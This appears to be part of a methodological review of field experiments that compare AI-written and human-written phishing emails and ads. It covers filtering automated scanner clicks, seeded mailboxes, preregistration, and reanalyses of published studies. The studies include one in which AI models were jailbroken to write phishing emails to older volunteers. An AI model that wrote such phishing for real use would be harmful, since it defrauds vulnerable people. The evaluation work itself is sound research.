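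Administrators also report automated clicks when the exemption should have worked. TechWiz42, in *Issues with False Positives in Phishing Simulations*, describes clicks from Microsoft addresses within a minute of delivery, despite having entered the domains, addresses and links in the exemption. GoldPhish's *Troubleshooting Guide* says the problem can persist after some allowlisting steps, especially in organisations with several layers of security. Igwubor (2025), in *Advanced Delivery Configured*, instead found test emails in quarantine after setting up the exemption. Some of these cases may be configuration mistakes. On Microsoft's forum in 2021, Sunka wrote that he had dealt with only one of his simulation's two sender addresses.

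The hospital study is better evidence, because its security team followed the vendors' instructions and the researchers checked the data. Even so, in two early months the team misconfigured the setting meant to stop Microsoft from crawling links in some campaigns. Ho and colleagues removed clicks from Microsoft's networks but kept any click the same recipient made from elsewhere. In each of two months, a separate mistake led Microsoft to quarantine nearly all the emails to one control cohort, and the researchers dropped that cohort's data for the month. In a test of AI persuasion, a mistake like this could keep one arm's messages from reaching people. Microsoft marks exempted messages as phishing simulations in its security portal, so an administrator can catch the problem early by counting the marked messages in each arm.

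A more basic problem with allowlisting is that a real attacker wouldn't be allowlisted. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) objects to US government rules that require companies to bypass their defences during phishing tests, because the results misrepresent the risk. Google adds that someone may forget to remove the exemption afterwards, leaving a gap for attackers to use.

Whether to allowlist the test emails depends on the research question. A test with allowlisting estimates how people would respond if the emails reached them, which is close to what "persuasion" means. Without it, the test estimates how many people an attacker would reach and fool, so the result also reflects the AI's skill at getting past filters. Researchers who want both answers can run four groups, with AI and human emails each sent from an allowlisted domain and from a similar one that isn't allowlisted.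 They have to measure automated clicks in every case.

### The pilot and the preregistration

A small pilot catches the worst failures. In *Microsoft Attack Simulator*, Bussie describes sending a simulation to ten users. The report showed that all ten had read the message and clicked the link, but none had opened it. Fortra (2026), a security company, advises customers to list every scanning product they use and run a test campaign before the real one.

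The pilot should send both writers' emails to a few unread mailboxes behind each combination of filter and host. It should also check that the server clocks agree and that the log records a click when a colleague makes one. A clean pilot is only mildly reassuring, because even if none of ten mailboxes logs a click, the true rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Security companies may also notice the pilot's domain, so it is sensible to use different domains for the main test.

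After the pilot, the researchers fix their filter rules in a preregistration, a dated plan that they file before collecting the main data. Without one, readers can't tell whether the researchers picked the rules because of the results. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, chose their exclusion rules after inspecting the data. They removed 22 people for clicking from several email programs, a nontrivial number next to the 285 clickers who remained, and a different rule might have seemed just as reasonable.

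The plan should also state the denominator for click rates. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) calculates them among people who opened the email, because the others could not have seen the security warning being tested. This choice is defensible if the warning appears only inside the message. When AI and human writers choose their own subject lines, the main analysis should include everyone who was sent a message.

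Commercial platforms may apply their own filters. SoSafe's customers can't switch its filter off, and a test already running when SoSafe introduced it would have used two definitions of a click. Before committing to a platform, researchers should get the supplier to agree to provide unfiltered records.

### Seeded mailboxes, decoy links and raw logs

A seeded mailbox sits behind the same security software as the real recipients' mailboxes, but no person reads it, so any click it logs is automated. The researchers assign seeded mailboxes to arms at random, within the same blocks as the recipients, and send them the same kinds of messages at the same times. If the AI personalises its emails, the researchers also need to invent profiles for the seeded mailboxes.

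The test mailboxes also need the same security policies as everyone else's. Microsoft lets administrators register special mailboxes for security teams, which receive mail unfiltered. Collecting test messages there would exempt them from the scanning that the researchers want to measure.

Existing accounts that nobody uses may make more realistic seeded mailboxes than new, empty ones. Ho and colleagues discarded users who never logged in to their email during the study, and the organisation that Zhuo and colleagues studied kept addresses for former staff. With the employer's permission, researchers could use accounts like these. They should select the accounts from log-in records made before the test and check that no old phone is still downloading the mail.

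An untouched mailbox can't reveal scans that a person's actions trigger. To look for these scans, colleagues can open the emails in a second, smaller set of mailboxes without clicking any links, and report the emails in a third set. If reporting produces automated clicks, the researchers can ask staff to report emails another way, as Fortra recommends. Phishing Tackle's *Allowlisting via Microsoft Advanced Delivery* warns that Microsoft's report button can still cause false clicks when the message has an attachment.

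Every message, including those to seeded mailboxes, should carry the same hidden decoy link. The link could make a filter more likely to flag an email, so the pilot should include some messages without it.

Finally, the researchers keep raw logs of every request and label visits in a separate file instead of deleting them, so they can undo a filtering rule if it turns out to be wrong. SoSafe similarly hides filtered clicks from its reports but keeps the records.

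### Classifying visits without knowing the arm

Rules will classify most visits, but some need human judgement, and a reviewer who hopes the AI will win may be slightly more inclined to count clicks on its emails as human. To prevent this, someone else can prepare the reviewer's file, replacing each recipient's identifier with a random number and removing the arm, the subject line and the text of the email. Different domains or sending times would also reveal the arm, which is another reason to keep them the same across arms.

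The preparer can also mix in unmarked visits to seeded mailboxes and deliberate clicks by colleagues to measure the reviewers' error rates in each arm. The reviewers lock their labels, including any "unknown" labels, before anyone reveals the arms.

### A worked example

Suppose each arm has 2,000 real recipients and 500 seeded mailboxes. In each arm, 60 seeded mailboxes log a click, so b, the share of recipients whose link software visits, is 12%. Among the real recipients, 416 in the AI arm and 310 in the human arm have at least one logged visit, which gives click rates of 20.8% and 15.5%. The correction (p − b) / (1 − b) then gives

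AI arm: (20.8 − 12) / (100 − 12) = 10.0%

human arm: (15.5 − 12) / (100 − 12) = 4.0%.

The uplift is 5.3 points before correction and 6.0 after. The corrected uplift has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 11.1 points, because the estimate of b is uncertain in each arm.

Biologists who test pesticides use the same formula, known as Abbott's formula, to allow for insects that would have died anyway. *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data* (Rosenheim and Hoy, 1989) criticised the common practice of correcting the estimate but keeping the uncorrected variance. Here that mistake would give an interval of 3.6 to 8.4, less than half the correct width.

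They also found that the best design usually has about as many treated subjects as controls, or slightly more. Here that would mean about 1,400 recipients and 1,100 seeded mailboxes per arm, which narrows the interval to about 1.7 to 10.4, but few employers will want to maintain 2,200 empty mailboxes across the two arms.

The result depends heavily on b being the same in both arms. The table holds the real recipients' clicks fixed and varies how many seeded mailboxes log a click in the AI arm.

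| Seeded mailboxes with a click, AI / human | Corrected rate, AI / human | Uplift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 13.9% / 4.0% | 9.9 | 5.3 to 14.6 |
| 60 / 60 | 10.0% / 4.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 to 11.1 |
| 80 / 60 | 5.7% / 4.0% | 1.7 | −3.8 to 7.3 |
| 90 / 60 | 3.4% / 4.0% | −0.6 | −6.3 to 5.2 |

Thirty extra clicks among 500 seeded mailboxes are enough to eliminate the AI's lead. Even with 60 clicks in each arm, the true difference in b could be about 4 points in either direction.

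Filtering helps here, as long as the researchers apply the same rules to the seeded mailboxes and correct for whatever software remains. Suppose they registered a main set of rules, along with a looser and a stricter version:

- The looser rules remove visits logged before delivery and visits from any address that opened the decoy link in the same email.
- The main rules also remove visits from security companies' networks.
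- The stricter rules also remove every visit within a minute of delivery.

| Rules | Recipients with a click, AI / human | Seeded mailboxes with a click, each arm | Corrected uplift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 416 / 310 | 60 | 6.0 | 1.0 to 11.1 |
| Looser | 272 / 157 | 20 | 6.0 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| Main | 212 / 99 | 6 | 5.7 | 3.6 to 7.8 |
| Stricter | 147 / 80 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 to 5.0 |

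The main rules cut the width of the interval by more than half and hardly change the estimate. The stricter rules lower the estimate considerably, to 3.4. They remove four more seeded mailboxes per arm than the main rules do, or 0.8%, which corresponds to about 16 of the 2,000 recipients. But they also remove 65 more clickers from the AI arm and 19 more from the human arm. Most of those 65 were probably people who clicked quickly, so 3.4 is too low. The AI leads in every version of the analysis, and the main estimate is the most useful.

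These intervals are approximate, especially where only two or six seeded mailboxes have a recorded click. They also don't account for clustering by gateway, so intervals for a test across many employers should be calculated by resampling whole employers.

### Consent, privacy and debriefing

Asking each employee's permission just before a phishing test would spoil it, so employers usually rely on general notice. Staff in the hospital study knew that simulations took place but not when, and the hospital assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs. Rozema and Davis acknowledge that consent to such exercises can't be fully voluntary because employees depend on their employer. In their study, the company never used individual results in personnel decisions, and its management asked the researchers to leave out distressing subjects such as family emergencies.

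In both studies, a university review board decided that the work wasn't human subjects research, because the researchers were analysing data from the employer's existing security programme. Researchers who commission deceptive emails to compare AI with human writers would find that harder to argue, and should expect a full ethics review. Alternatively, they could recruit volunteers who agree to receive test messages at some point over the next few months. These volunteers will probably be more suspicious than usual, which lowers click rates and may change the uplift, but random assignment keeps the arms comparable.

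The plan also needs a stopping rule. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a training experiment in which a simulated email from a chief executive caused so much confusion that the company cancelled the email. That experiment had several other emails to fall back on. In a two-arm test, the researchers should stop both arms together, since continuing with one would give its participants more time to respond.

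The signals that separate people from software are also personal data. *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018) describes how tracking images can collect a recipient's reading habits, system details and location without consent, and how a sender can link this information to a named person through the email address. Recording pointer movements and typing collects even more personal data. Researchers should collect only the signals that their registered rules use, and never store passwords. The hospital's data showed which company's network a click came from, which was enough to remove the clicks from Microsoft's crawler.

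Some rules need the full address, for instance to match a click with a visit to the decoy link. The researchers can make the match, save the result, and delete the address on a date set in the preregistration. The blind review and the alternative analyses have to be finished by that date, because the complete raw logs can't be rechecked afterward. Personal links should contain a random identifier such as k7f3q, not a name or email address, because links can become public. Resing wrote a master's thesis on information that Microsoft's Safe Links exposes in this way.

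Debriefing has to wait until the last message has gone out, or the first people to hear will warn the rest. The researchers should then tell every recipient, including those who didn't click, what they sent and why. The hospital gave no debriefing beyond the training page that some clickers saw. If recipients can withdraw their data after the debriefing, embarrassed clickers may do so more often than others, and one arm may have more of them. The researchers should therefore publish the number of withdrawals in each arm, which they can do without keeping any data about the people who withdrew.

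### A reporting checklist

A published field test should state:

1. how many organisations and recipients took part, which mail providers they used, and how the researchers assigned them
2. which domains, link formats, topics and sending times the arms shared
3. whether the messages were exempt from scanning, and how the researchers checked this in each arm
4. how many messages each arm sent, and how many the mail systems rejected or quarantined
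5. the filter rules, the date of registration, and any later changes
6. the number of seeded mailboxes in each arm, and how many logged a click before and after filtering
7. the number of recipients with a click in each arm before and after filtering, and the number of unknowns
8. who classified the visits, and how the researchers hid the arm from them
9. the uplift under the main, looser and stricter rules, with intervals that include the uncertainty in b
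10. the arrangements for consent and debriefing, and the withdrawals in each arm

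## How far published AI phishing results can be trusted

Calculating tipping points and putting every rate on the same denominator leaves some published AI phishing results almost untouched and changes others considerably.

### 101 volunteers and four kinds of email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know anyone would record their clicks. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. The control group received an email adapted from spam, and a second group received one written by human experts. In the third group, AI looked up each person and wrote them an individual email. The fourth group's emails came from the same AI, but the researchers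 could correct them first.

The outcome was the share of everyone in the group who clicked a personal link. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the 2026 journal paper on the experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, gives unrounded rates, which imply the counts below. The two papers describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

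| Email | Clicked | Click rate | Tipping point against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 48% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 48% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 50% |

The AI's lead over the control email is 42.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 65. Ordinary scanners could have opened the links because nobody had allowlisted the emails, and the 2024 paper describes no step for removing such visits. But 23 of the 26 control emails had no logged visit, so scanners weren't opening every link. To produce the whole lead, they would have had to open the links of about 12 of the 26 people in the AI arm and of nobody in the control arm.

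The volunteers' survey answers are better evidence. Anyone who clicked landed on a survey that asked why. One person mentioned a job search and a background in biomechanics, and another trusted the email because it had relevant information about their research. About 40% of the answers in the two AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with none in the control group. A link scanner wouldn't have written these answers. Still, the answers only partly corroborate the clicks, because people who hadn't clicked received the same questions a week later, and the researchers don't report how many of the 44 clickers replied.

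So most of the clicks were probably human. The size of the 42-point lead is much less useful, because the control email was weak. It advertised a $320 research workshop, and in the version printed in the 2024 paper, the eight-week workshop began on 1 February 2024. The experts' email gives an application deadline of 15 November 2024, so unless the printed dates differ from the ones sent, the control group was reading about a workshop that had ended months earlier. The experts' email beat the control by as much as the AI's emails did, which suggests that the lead came from comparing a plausible offer with an implausible one and had little to do with AI.

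Heiding and colleagues also conclude that the AI performed on par with human experts. Its click rate was 0.3 percentage points lower, but with about 25 people per arm, the 95% interval runs from 28 points behind to 27 points ahead. A formatting mistake also complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The researchers point out that this difference could be due to chance. But a link several lines long is easier to tap by accident, and without the mistake the experts might have had a lower click rate than the AI.

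Only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity, which Heiding and colleagues defined as claiming the reward within a week or clicking. They suggest that the others may not check their email often, in which case the true rates would be higher. But dividing by the active volunteers would be a mistake, because clicking itself counts as activity. An arm with more clicks automatically has more active people, and a scanner's click could make an absent volunteer look active.

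Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Most of that advantage comes from saved time, so automated clicks would hardly affect it. Using the global average wage and the highest assumed rate of turning clicks into money, they estimate a profit of about $342 an hour for AI and $9 for the experts. Halving the AI's click rate would still leave $168 an hour. But the calculation counts 30 minutes of work for every expert email, although everyone in the expert group received the same text. Spreading those 30 minutes over the 24 recipients would raise the experts' profit to about $277 an hour. The researchers reasonably reply that one text wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience, but their experiment didn't include experts writing to each person individually.

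### 7,741 university addresses

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They found public information online about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Of these, 100 randomly chosen people received emails that a security researcher had written for them individually, and 3,310 received emails that AI had written for them individually. The other 600 received one of two generic emails, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by AI. The 3,731 employees without public information could receive only the generic emails.

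The outcome was again a click. The published rates are 10.0% for personalised AI emails, 24.2% for personalised human emails, 3.7% for generic AI emails and 4.1% for generic human emails. Czybik and colleagues state that they divide by delivered emails, but the 10.0% is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. The table gives each group's rate per email sent and per email delivered.

| Group | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Of sent | Of delivered |
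|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI, people with public information | 300 | 264 | 18 | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Generic, human, people with public information | 300 | 283 | 14 | 4.7% | 4.9% |

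Mixing the denominators made the AI's lead look slightly smaller than it was. A bigger problem is that the published comparison involves different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, but most recipients of the generic emails did not. Among recipients of generic emails, 5.3% of those with public information clicked, compared with 3.0% of those without, so the personalised emails went to people who were already more likely to click. Their addresses may have been more often in use, or their jobs may have involved more email from strangers.

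The last two rows of the table avoid this problem, because the researchers chose those 600 people at random from the same pool as the recipients of personalised emails. Among people with public information, the personalised AI emails got 1.9 times as many clicks per email sent as the generic ones. The paper's abstract describes the effect as almost a tripling, and the text gives a ratio of 2.74. That ratio seems to come from dividing the click rate for all personalised emails, including the human-written ones, by the rate for all generic emails.

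Delivery rates also differed between the arms. The mail system accepted 96.0% of the personalised AI emails, 80.1% of the generic AI emails and 88.6% of the generic human ones. Czybik and colleagues collected the addresses from the web and couldn't check beforehand which were still active, but dead addresses can't explain the gap between the two generic emails. Among people without public information, random assignment should have given both emails about the same share of dead addresses, yet delivery was 78.9% for one and 87.6% for the other. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large in groups of this size. The messages or the way they were sent must have affected delivery, so it is safer to measure results as a share of emails sent than of emails delivered.

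| Personalised AI emails compared with | Uplift, of sent | Tipping point | Uplift, of delivered | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic human email, all recipients | 6.3 points | 6.6% | 6.3 points | 6.5% |
| Generic AI email, all recipients | 7.0 points | 7.2% | 6.6 points | 6.9% |
| Generic human email, people with public information | 5.3 points | 5.6% | 5.4 points | 5.7% |
| Generic AI email, people with public information | 4.0 points | 4.2% | 3.6 points | 3.8% |

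### Could scanners have produced the university result?

These tipping points are low enough to take seriously. The university whitelisted the sending server in its spam filter, but that doesn't stop every scanner, and Czybik and colleagues describe no check for automated clicks. Only 19 of the 498 clickers filled in an optional survey, including 11 of the 330 who had clicked on a personalised AI email, so the log is the only evidence for nearly all the clicks.

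Of the 1,865 people without public information who were sent the generic AI email, 47 (2.5%) clicked. Software that treated every message alike therefore can't have visited links in much more than 2.5% of the emails. Automated visits could explain the AI's lead only if software visited links in the personalised emails more often than in the generic ones.

It might have done so, since every personalised email was different and they were sent from several domains. But Czybik and colleagues report that the university's security products flagged only one of 3,949 emails, so scanners that open only suspicious links would probably have opened few of the links in these emails.

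Automated clicks alone are also unlikely to explain the result. Among people with public information, software would have had to visit the links of about 184 people in the AI arm to account for the difference from the generic human email. That is more than half of the arm's 330 clicks. SoSafe estimates that about 8% of clicks in its own phishing simulations are automated, which would be about 26 clicks here.

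Differences within the AI arm support the same conclusion. The third of recipients with the most public information about them had a click rate of 6.0%, compared with 11.9% for the rest. If software had visited 5.6% of the personalised emails regardless of who received them, only about 0.5% of this group would have clicked themselves. That is hard to believe, although software might have treated the groups differently.

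The choice of generic email also affects the size of the AI's lead. In 2024 the same university ran two exercises with human-written password emails, and 5.3% and 7.0% of the delivered emails drew a click. Those exercises covered different staff at another time, so they aren't a proper comparison arm. Still, against an email with a 7.0% click rate, the AI's lead would have been about half as large.

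### AI against a human writer at the university

Unlike the uplifts above, the 100 individually written human emails allow a comparison between AI and a person doing the same job. The writer, a senior researcher in phishing and security, had the same information and sender identities as the AI, with five minutes to research each person and two to write each email. The recipients came from the same random draw.

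Of the emails sent, 24.0% of the human writer's drew a click, compared with 10.0% of the AI's, so the AI's uplift is −14.0 points (95% interval −22.5 to −5.6). To produce that gap, software would have had to visit the links of about 16 of the 100 people in the human arm and none in the AI arm. Both arms received unique emails from the same set of senders, so a gateway was less likely to treat them differently than it was with personalised and generic emails. The result still depends on one skilled writer.

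AI did not help with the generic emails either. The AI's survey invitation drew clicks from 3.0% of recipients and the human's password notice from 3.6%, and chance could easily produce that difference. The two emails had different subjects and the human one contained the link twice, so this comparison also fails to isolate the effect of the writer. But it supports the view that the AI's lead over generic email came from personalisation, and that a person could personalise better than these models, though far more slowly.

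### 108 older volunteers and no comparison arm

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails within a few days, and a web server recorded who opened the personal links. Twelve people clicked once each, which is 11% of the people but 4.5% of the 268 emails.

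Everyone received AI-written emails, so the study can't show uplift or a tipping point. The 11% also can't be compared with the 54% among university volunteers, because the recipients, the emails and the number of attempts all differed. Heiding and Lermen call the twelve people "compromised", although these people only opened a page that described the study and asked some questions.

The clicks look credible. The researchers don't describe filtering out automated clicks, but none of the 73 emails written by the DeepSeek and GPT models drew a logged click, so a scanner can't have been following the links in every message. Some of the people who clicked also agreed to interviews, including an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam.

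The results for individual models deserve less weight. Eight of 91 emails from Meta's model drew a click, as did three of 83 from Grok and one of 22 from Claude. (Adding the DeepSeek and GPT emails brings the number of emails to 269, one more than the stated total.) The researchers don't say they assigned models to recipients at random, and the emails differed in subject. Even a model with no clicks from 40 emails could have a true click rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

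### Larger tests and vendors' figures

Czybik and colleagues summarise three other large tests from 2025, none of which used individually personalised emails. The largest, by Weinz and colleagues, had 36,699 participants. Click rates exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails did better than traditional phishing in some cases. Sniegowski's master's thesis, with 23,743 participants, found that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible. Bethany and colleagues tested 9,129 people at a university and found that AI could match human writers at lateral phishing, where the email comes from an account inside the organisation.

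The summary doesn't include clicks by arm, so tipping points can't be calculated from it. High click rates at a few small companies should be checked against results by employer in the full paper, because a single gateway could have produced them. A finding that AI matched human writers also needs checking, because automated clicks in both arms could have hidden a real difference.

Vendors' statistics need the same scrutiny. Czybik and colleagues quote figures from the security company Barracuda that spear phishing, which targets particular people, makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. Those figures may explain why personalisation worries companies, but they don't compare AI-written phishing with any other kind. To support a claim that AI emails get more clicks, a vendor would need to report how many recipients each arm had, how many of them clicked, and the dates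 of any change in filtering.

### How two training trials handled false clicks

Two trials of anti-phishing training show how researchers can clean data from large field tests. Both counted clicks on simulated phishing emails sent to more than 12,000 employees, though neither compared AI with human writers.

In the hospital trial, Ho and colleagues filtered the list of participants as well as the clicks. The hospital's security team used personnel records to exclude anyone who wasn't an active, full-time employee in a given month. They also removed shared and temporary addresses, and people who never logged in to their email during the study, which left 19,789 employees. Logging in is a post-treatment variable, but a phishing email is very unlikely to determine whether someone logs in at all over eight months.

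The rule for removing Microsoft's crawler would suit a test of AI persuasion well because it relied on the network each click came from. A more persuasive email may make people click sooner, but it won't change which network they use.

The cleaned data also limit how much scanning could remain. Two emails about account problems had failure rates of only 1.8% and 1.9%, so software that opened all emails equally often can't have added much more than that to any email's rate. Scanners that reacted to particular messages could have added more to the rates of other emails. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, which fits both leftover scanners and impatient staff.

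Rozema and Davis acknowledge the problem more openly but describe doing less to correct it. They write that gateways, antivirus programs and browser extensions may all have produced false clicks in their trial at a financial technology company. Their methods section does not mention removing these clicks, but they argue that the large sample and the balance between groups reduce the effect on their conclusions.

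The argument about balance is a good one for the paper's main result. All the training groups received emails randomly assigned from the same templates, so there is no obvious reason scanning would have differed between groups. Equal scanning would only have shrunk the difference between trained and untrained employees, which was small anyway, at 10.5% and 9.8%. Sample size is a weaker argument because adding recipients doesn't remove a bias, and the untrained group had only 462 people.

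The study's other main result is that click rates rose from 7.0% for easy phishing emails to 15.0% for hard ones. The tipping point for this result is 8.6%. The hard emails probably fooled more people, but scanners may also have reacted differently to them because the messages themselves differ, as they do when AI competes with a human writer. Randomly assigning recipients balances the groups but can't rule this out.

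### Results from older models

The AI emails in these studies came from models far behind those of late 2026. Heiding and colleagues used two models from 2024, GPT-4o to research people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them. Czybik and colleagues generated their personalised emails with small open models that run on a single graphics card, partly for privacy and partly because they assumed an attacker would avoid commercial services.

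The age of the results limits what they show about current models, though it doesn't affect whether the clicks came from humans. By the researchers' own ratings, the share of AI phishing emails that needed no changes rose from 25% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. A newer model might well close the 14-point gap to the human writer at the university. It could also outperform that writer, who had seven minutes per email, although Czybik and colleagues treat the writer's result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve.

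They also regard their AI click rate as a lower bound, since they used weak models and warned staff beforehand that phishing exercises were coming. That would follow if people had made all the clicks. But automated clicks raise the measured rate, and without an estimate of how many there were, the true rate for these models could be below 10%.

### Ranking the estimates

The table ranks the comparisons by how safely we can attribute their results to people rather than software. The university comparisons of personalised and generic emails include only people about whom public information was available, and all the university rates are shares of emails sent.

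| Rank | Comparison | Difference, in points | 95% interval | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI over a spam-like control (Heiding and colleagues) | 42.3 | 20 to 65 | 48% |
| 2 | Personalised human over personalised AI (Czybik and colleagues) | 14.0 | 5.6 to 22.5 | 16%, in the human arm |
| 3 | Personalised AI over generic human (Czybik and colleagues) | 5.3 | 2.7 to 7.9 | 5.6% |
| 4 | Personalised AI over generic AI (Czybik and colleagues) | 4.0 | 1.1 to 6.8 | 4.2% |
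| 5 | AI level with human experts (Heiding and colleagues) | −0.3 | −28 to 27 | None |

The first result has the highest tipping point and the only substantial written answers from recipients. It is good evidence that AI can write an email that people click on, but the control email was too unconvincing to show reliably how much AI adds. The second result is more useful for comparing AI with a skilled person, though the models tested were small and are now out of date.

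The third result is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It would lose statistical significance if about 91 of the clicks in the AI arm, or 28%, were automated. The fourth would lose significance if 37 were automated, or 11%. SoSafe reports automated shares well above 11% at some employers, so chance and automated scanning could plausibly explain all of the fourth result. The intervals for all three university results are also somewhat too narrow, because they don't account for clustering behind the university's shared security systems.

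The fifth result ranks last because the experiment was too small to show that AI and the experts were equally good. The study of older volunteers is not ranked because it had no comparison arm. Sending a single human-written email to a random half of the volunteers would have provided a comparison arm.

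## Tests on advertising and social platforms

In an email test, researchers log visits on their own server and can go back and examine each one. On an advertising or social platform, the company does most of the counting and gives researchers totals. Ad links also have no personal identifiers, since everyone who sees the same version of an ad gets the same link. Even if that link leads to the researchers' own website, they can't tell from their log who saw the ad and ignored it.

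### What the platform counts

Google's *Industry standards for measuring clicks*, a help page from when its ad service was called AdWords, describes a typical arrangement. Google logs each click, removes those it considers invalid, and reports the rest by campaign, ad group and keyword. It tells only its auditors how the filter works, because fraudsters could use the details. Google acknowledges that it probably won't catch all invalid traffic, even though the Media Rating Council accredits its click counts.

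The totals also don't measure the share of people who clicked, because Google can count several clicks on one display of an ad if enough time passes between them.

Researchers can't rerun such a filter with looser or stricter rules, or check whether it removed more genuine clicks from one arm than the other. But Google shows advertisers how many clicks it filtered out of each campaign each day, so researchers who run each arm as its own campaign can see whether the filter removed far more clicks from one than the other.

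### How the platform chooses who sees each version

Researchers can compare an AI-written ad with a human-written one on Facebook by using the A/B test that its owner, Meta, offers advertisers. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta delivers the ads in such tests.

1. The researchers choose an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks.
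2. Meta randomly assigns each user in the audience to one version. This makes her eligible to see that version but doesn't guarantee that she will.
3. Whenever there is space for an ad on her screen, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at her. An ad's chances depend on the advertiser's bid and on Meta's prediction of how likely she is to do what the advertiser wants.
4. If her version wins, she sees it. Otherwise she sees someone else's ad.

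The platform's predictions depend on the ad, so the AI version may win auctions for one kind of person and the human version for another. These predictions can also change during the test as the platform collects data on who clicks. Random assignment made the eligible groups alike, but the people who see the two ads can be quite different. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

In a hypothetical test with no bots, older users click on ads about three times as often as younger ones, and Meta's system shows the AI version mostly to older users.

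| | AI version | Human version |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to older users | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Clicks by older users | 210 (3.0%) | 99 (3.3%) |
| Shown to younger users | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Clicks by younger users | 30 (1.0%) | 77 (1.1%) |
| All clicks | 240 of 10,000 (2.4%) | 176 of 10,000 (1.8%) |

The AI version does better overall, even though the human version does better in both age groups. If Meta had shown both ads to an even mix of ages, the human version would have led 2.2% to 2.0%.

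This resembles the problem with delivered emails, where a gateway determined who received each message. It is worse in one respect, because the ad platform selects people for their likelihood of responding. Dividing clicks by the number of eligible users doesn't help here. With 100,000 eligible users per version, the AI would still have 240 clicks to the human writer's 176.

The platform can also deliver two ads differently when people can't tell them apart. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) describes ads that looked identical to users but appeared partisan to Facebook's classification system. Their delivery was skewed along political lines about as much as it was for visibly different ads. A comparison of AI and human political ads could therefore be biased by how software classifies the text, before anyone has reacted to it.

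### How common uneven delivery is, and what reduces it

Burtch and colleagues had access to Meta's internal data, and four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They examined 181,890 A/B tests and compared the people who saw each version on 86 characteristics. For each characteristic, they divided the difference in averages by the standard deviation. In 22% of cases, the result exceeded 0.2, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

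Meta's other kind of experiment, the Lift test, compares people who can see a campaign with people who can't. The second group goes through the same auctions, but Meta removes the ad just before it would appear. Among 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences between the two groups exceeded 0.2. A Lift test is therefore a sound way to learn whether an AI-written campaign had an effect. It doesn't establish whether the AI wrote better than a person, because two campaigns with separate Lift tests may reach different audiences.

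Researchers disagree about how well ad platform tests can isolate the effect of the writing. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, argue that platforms deliver ads to mixes of users that differ in ways the experimenter can't detect, so the effect of the content is confounded with the effect of the targeting. Burtch and colleagues agree that this usually happens but think careful settings can greatly reduce it. When both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bid, about 5% of differences exceeded 0.2 if the goal was to reach many people, compared with 14% if it was a purchase or similar action.

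The strictest settings also required a single still image per version and about one view per person. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and none of their differences exceeded 0.2. A search of the previous two years found 17 more such tests, with similar results. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and Burtch and colleagues don't claim that any settings guarantee balance.

Outside researchers see only the age and gender of the people reached. Burtch and colleagues advise them to distrust a test if the t-statistic for any difference in age or gender is above 1.5, since hidden differences tend to appear at about that point. (A t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error.)

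*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how the comments under an ad affect behaviour, adds another safeguard. It split the budget evenly, launched all the ads together and aimed for one view per user. It also spent enough, over several weeks, to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area. If 95% of the people eligible for each version of the ad see it, the platform has little room to choose who does.

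Researchers don't always need to remove the platform's influence on the results. Someone who buys ads to spread propaganda gets the targeting along with the text, so an ordinary A/B test estimates the effect that buyer would get, though it doesn't measure how persuasive the text is on its own.

### Experiments with AI-written ads

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) tested 50 ads at once. A language model proposed variants of human-written ads, and a ranking based on past experiments guided a round of refinement. The six best ads were all AI-refined, and the best of them got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written ad.

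That figure compares the winners of two groups, and winners usually owe part of their result to luck. The number of AI-refined ads among the 50 also matters. If all 50 were equally good, AI-refined ads would take all six top places about 1% of the time if there were 25 of them, and about 24% of the time if there were 40.

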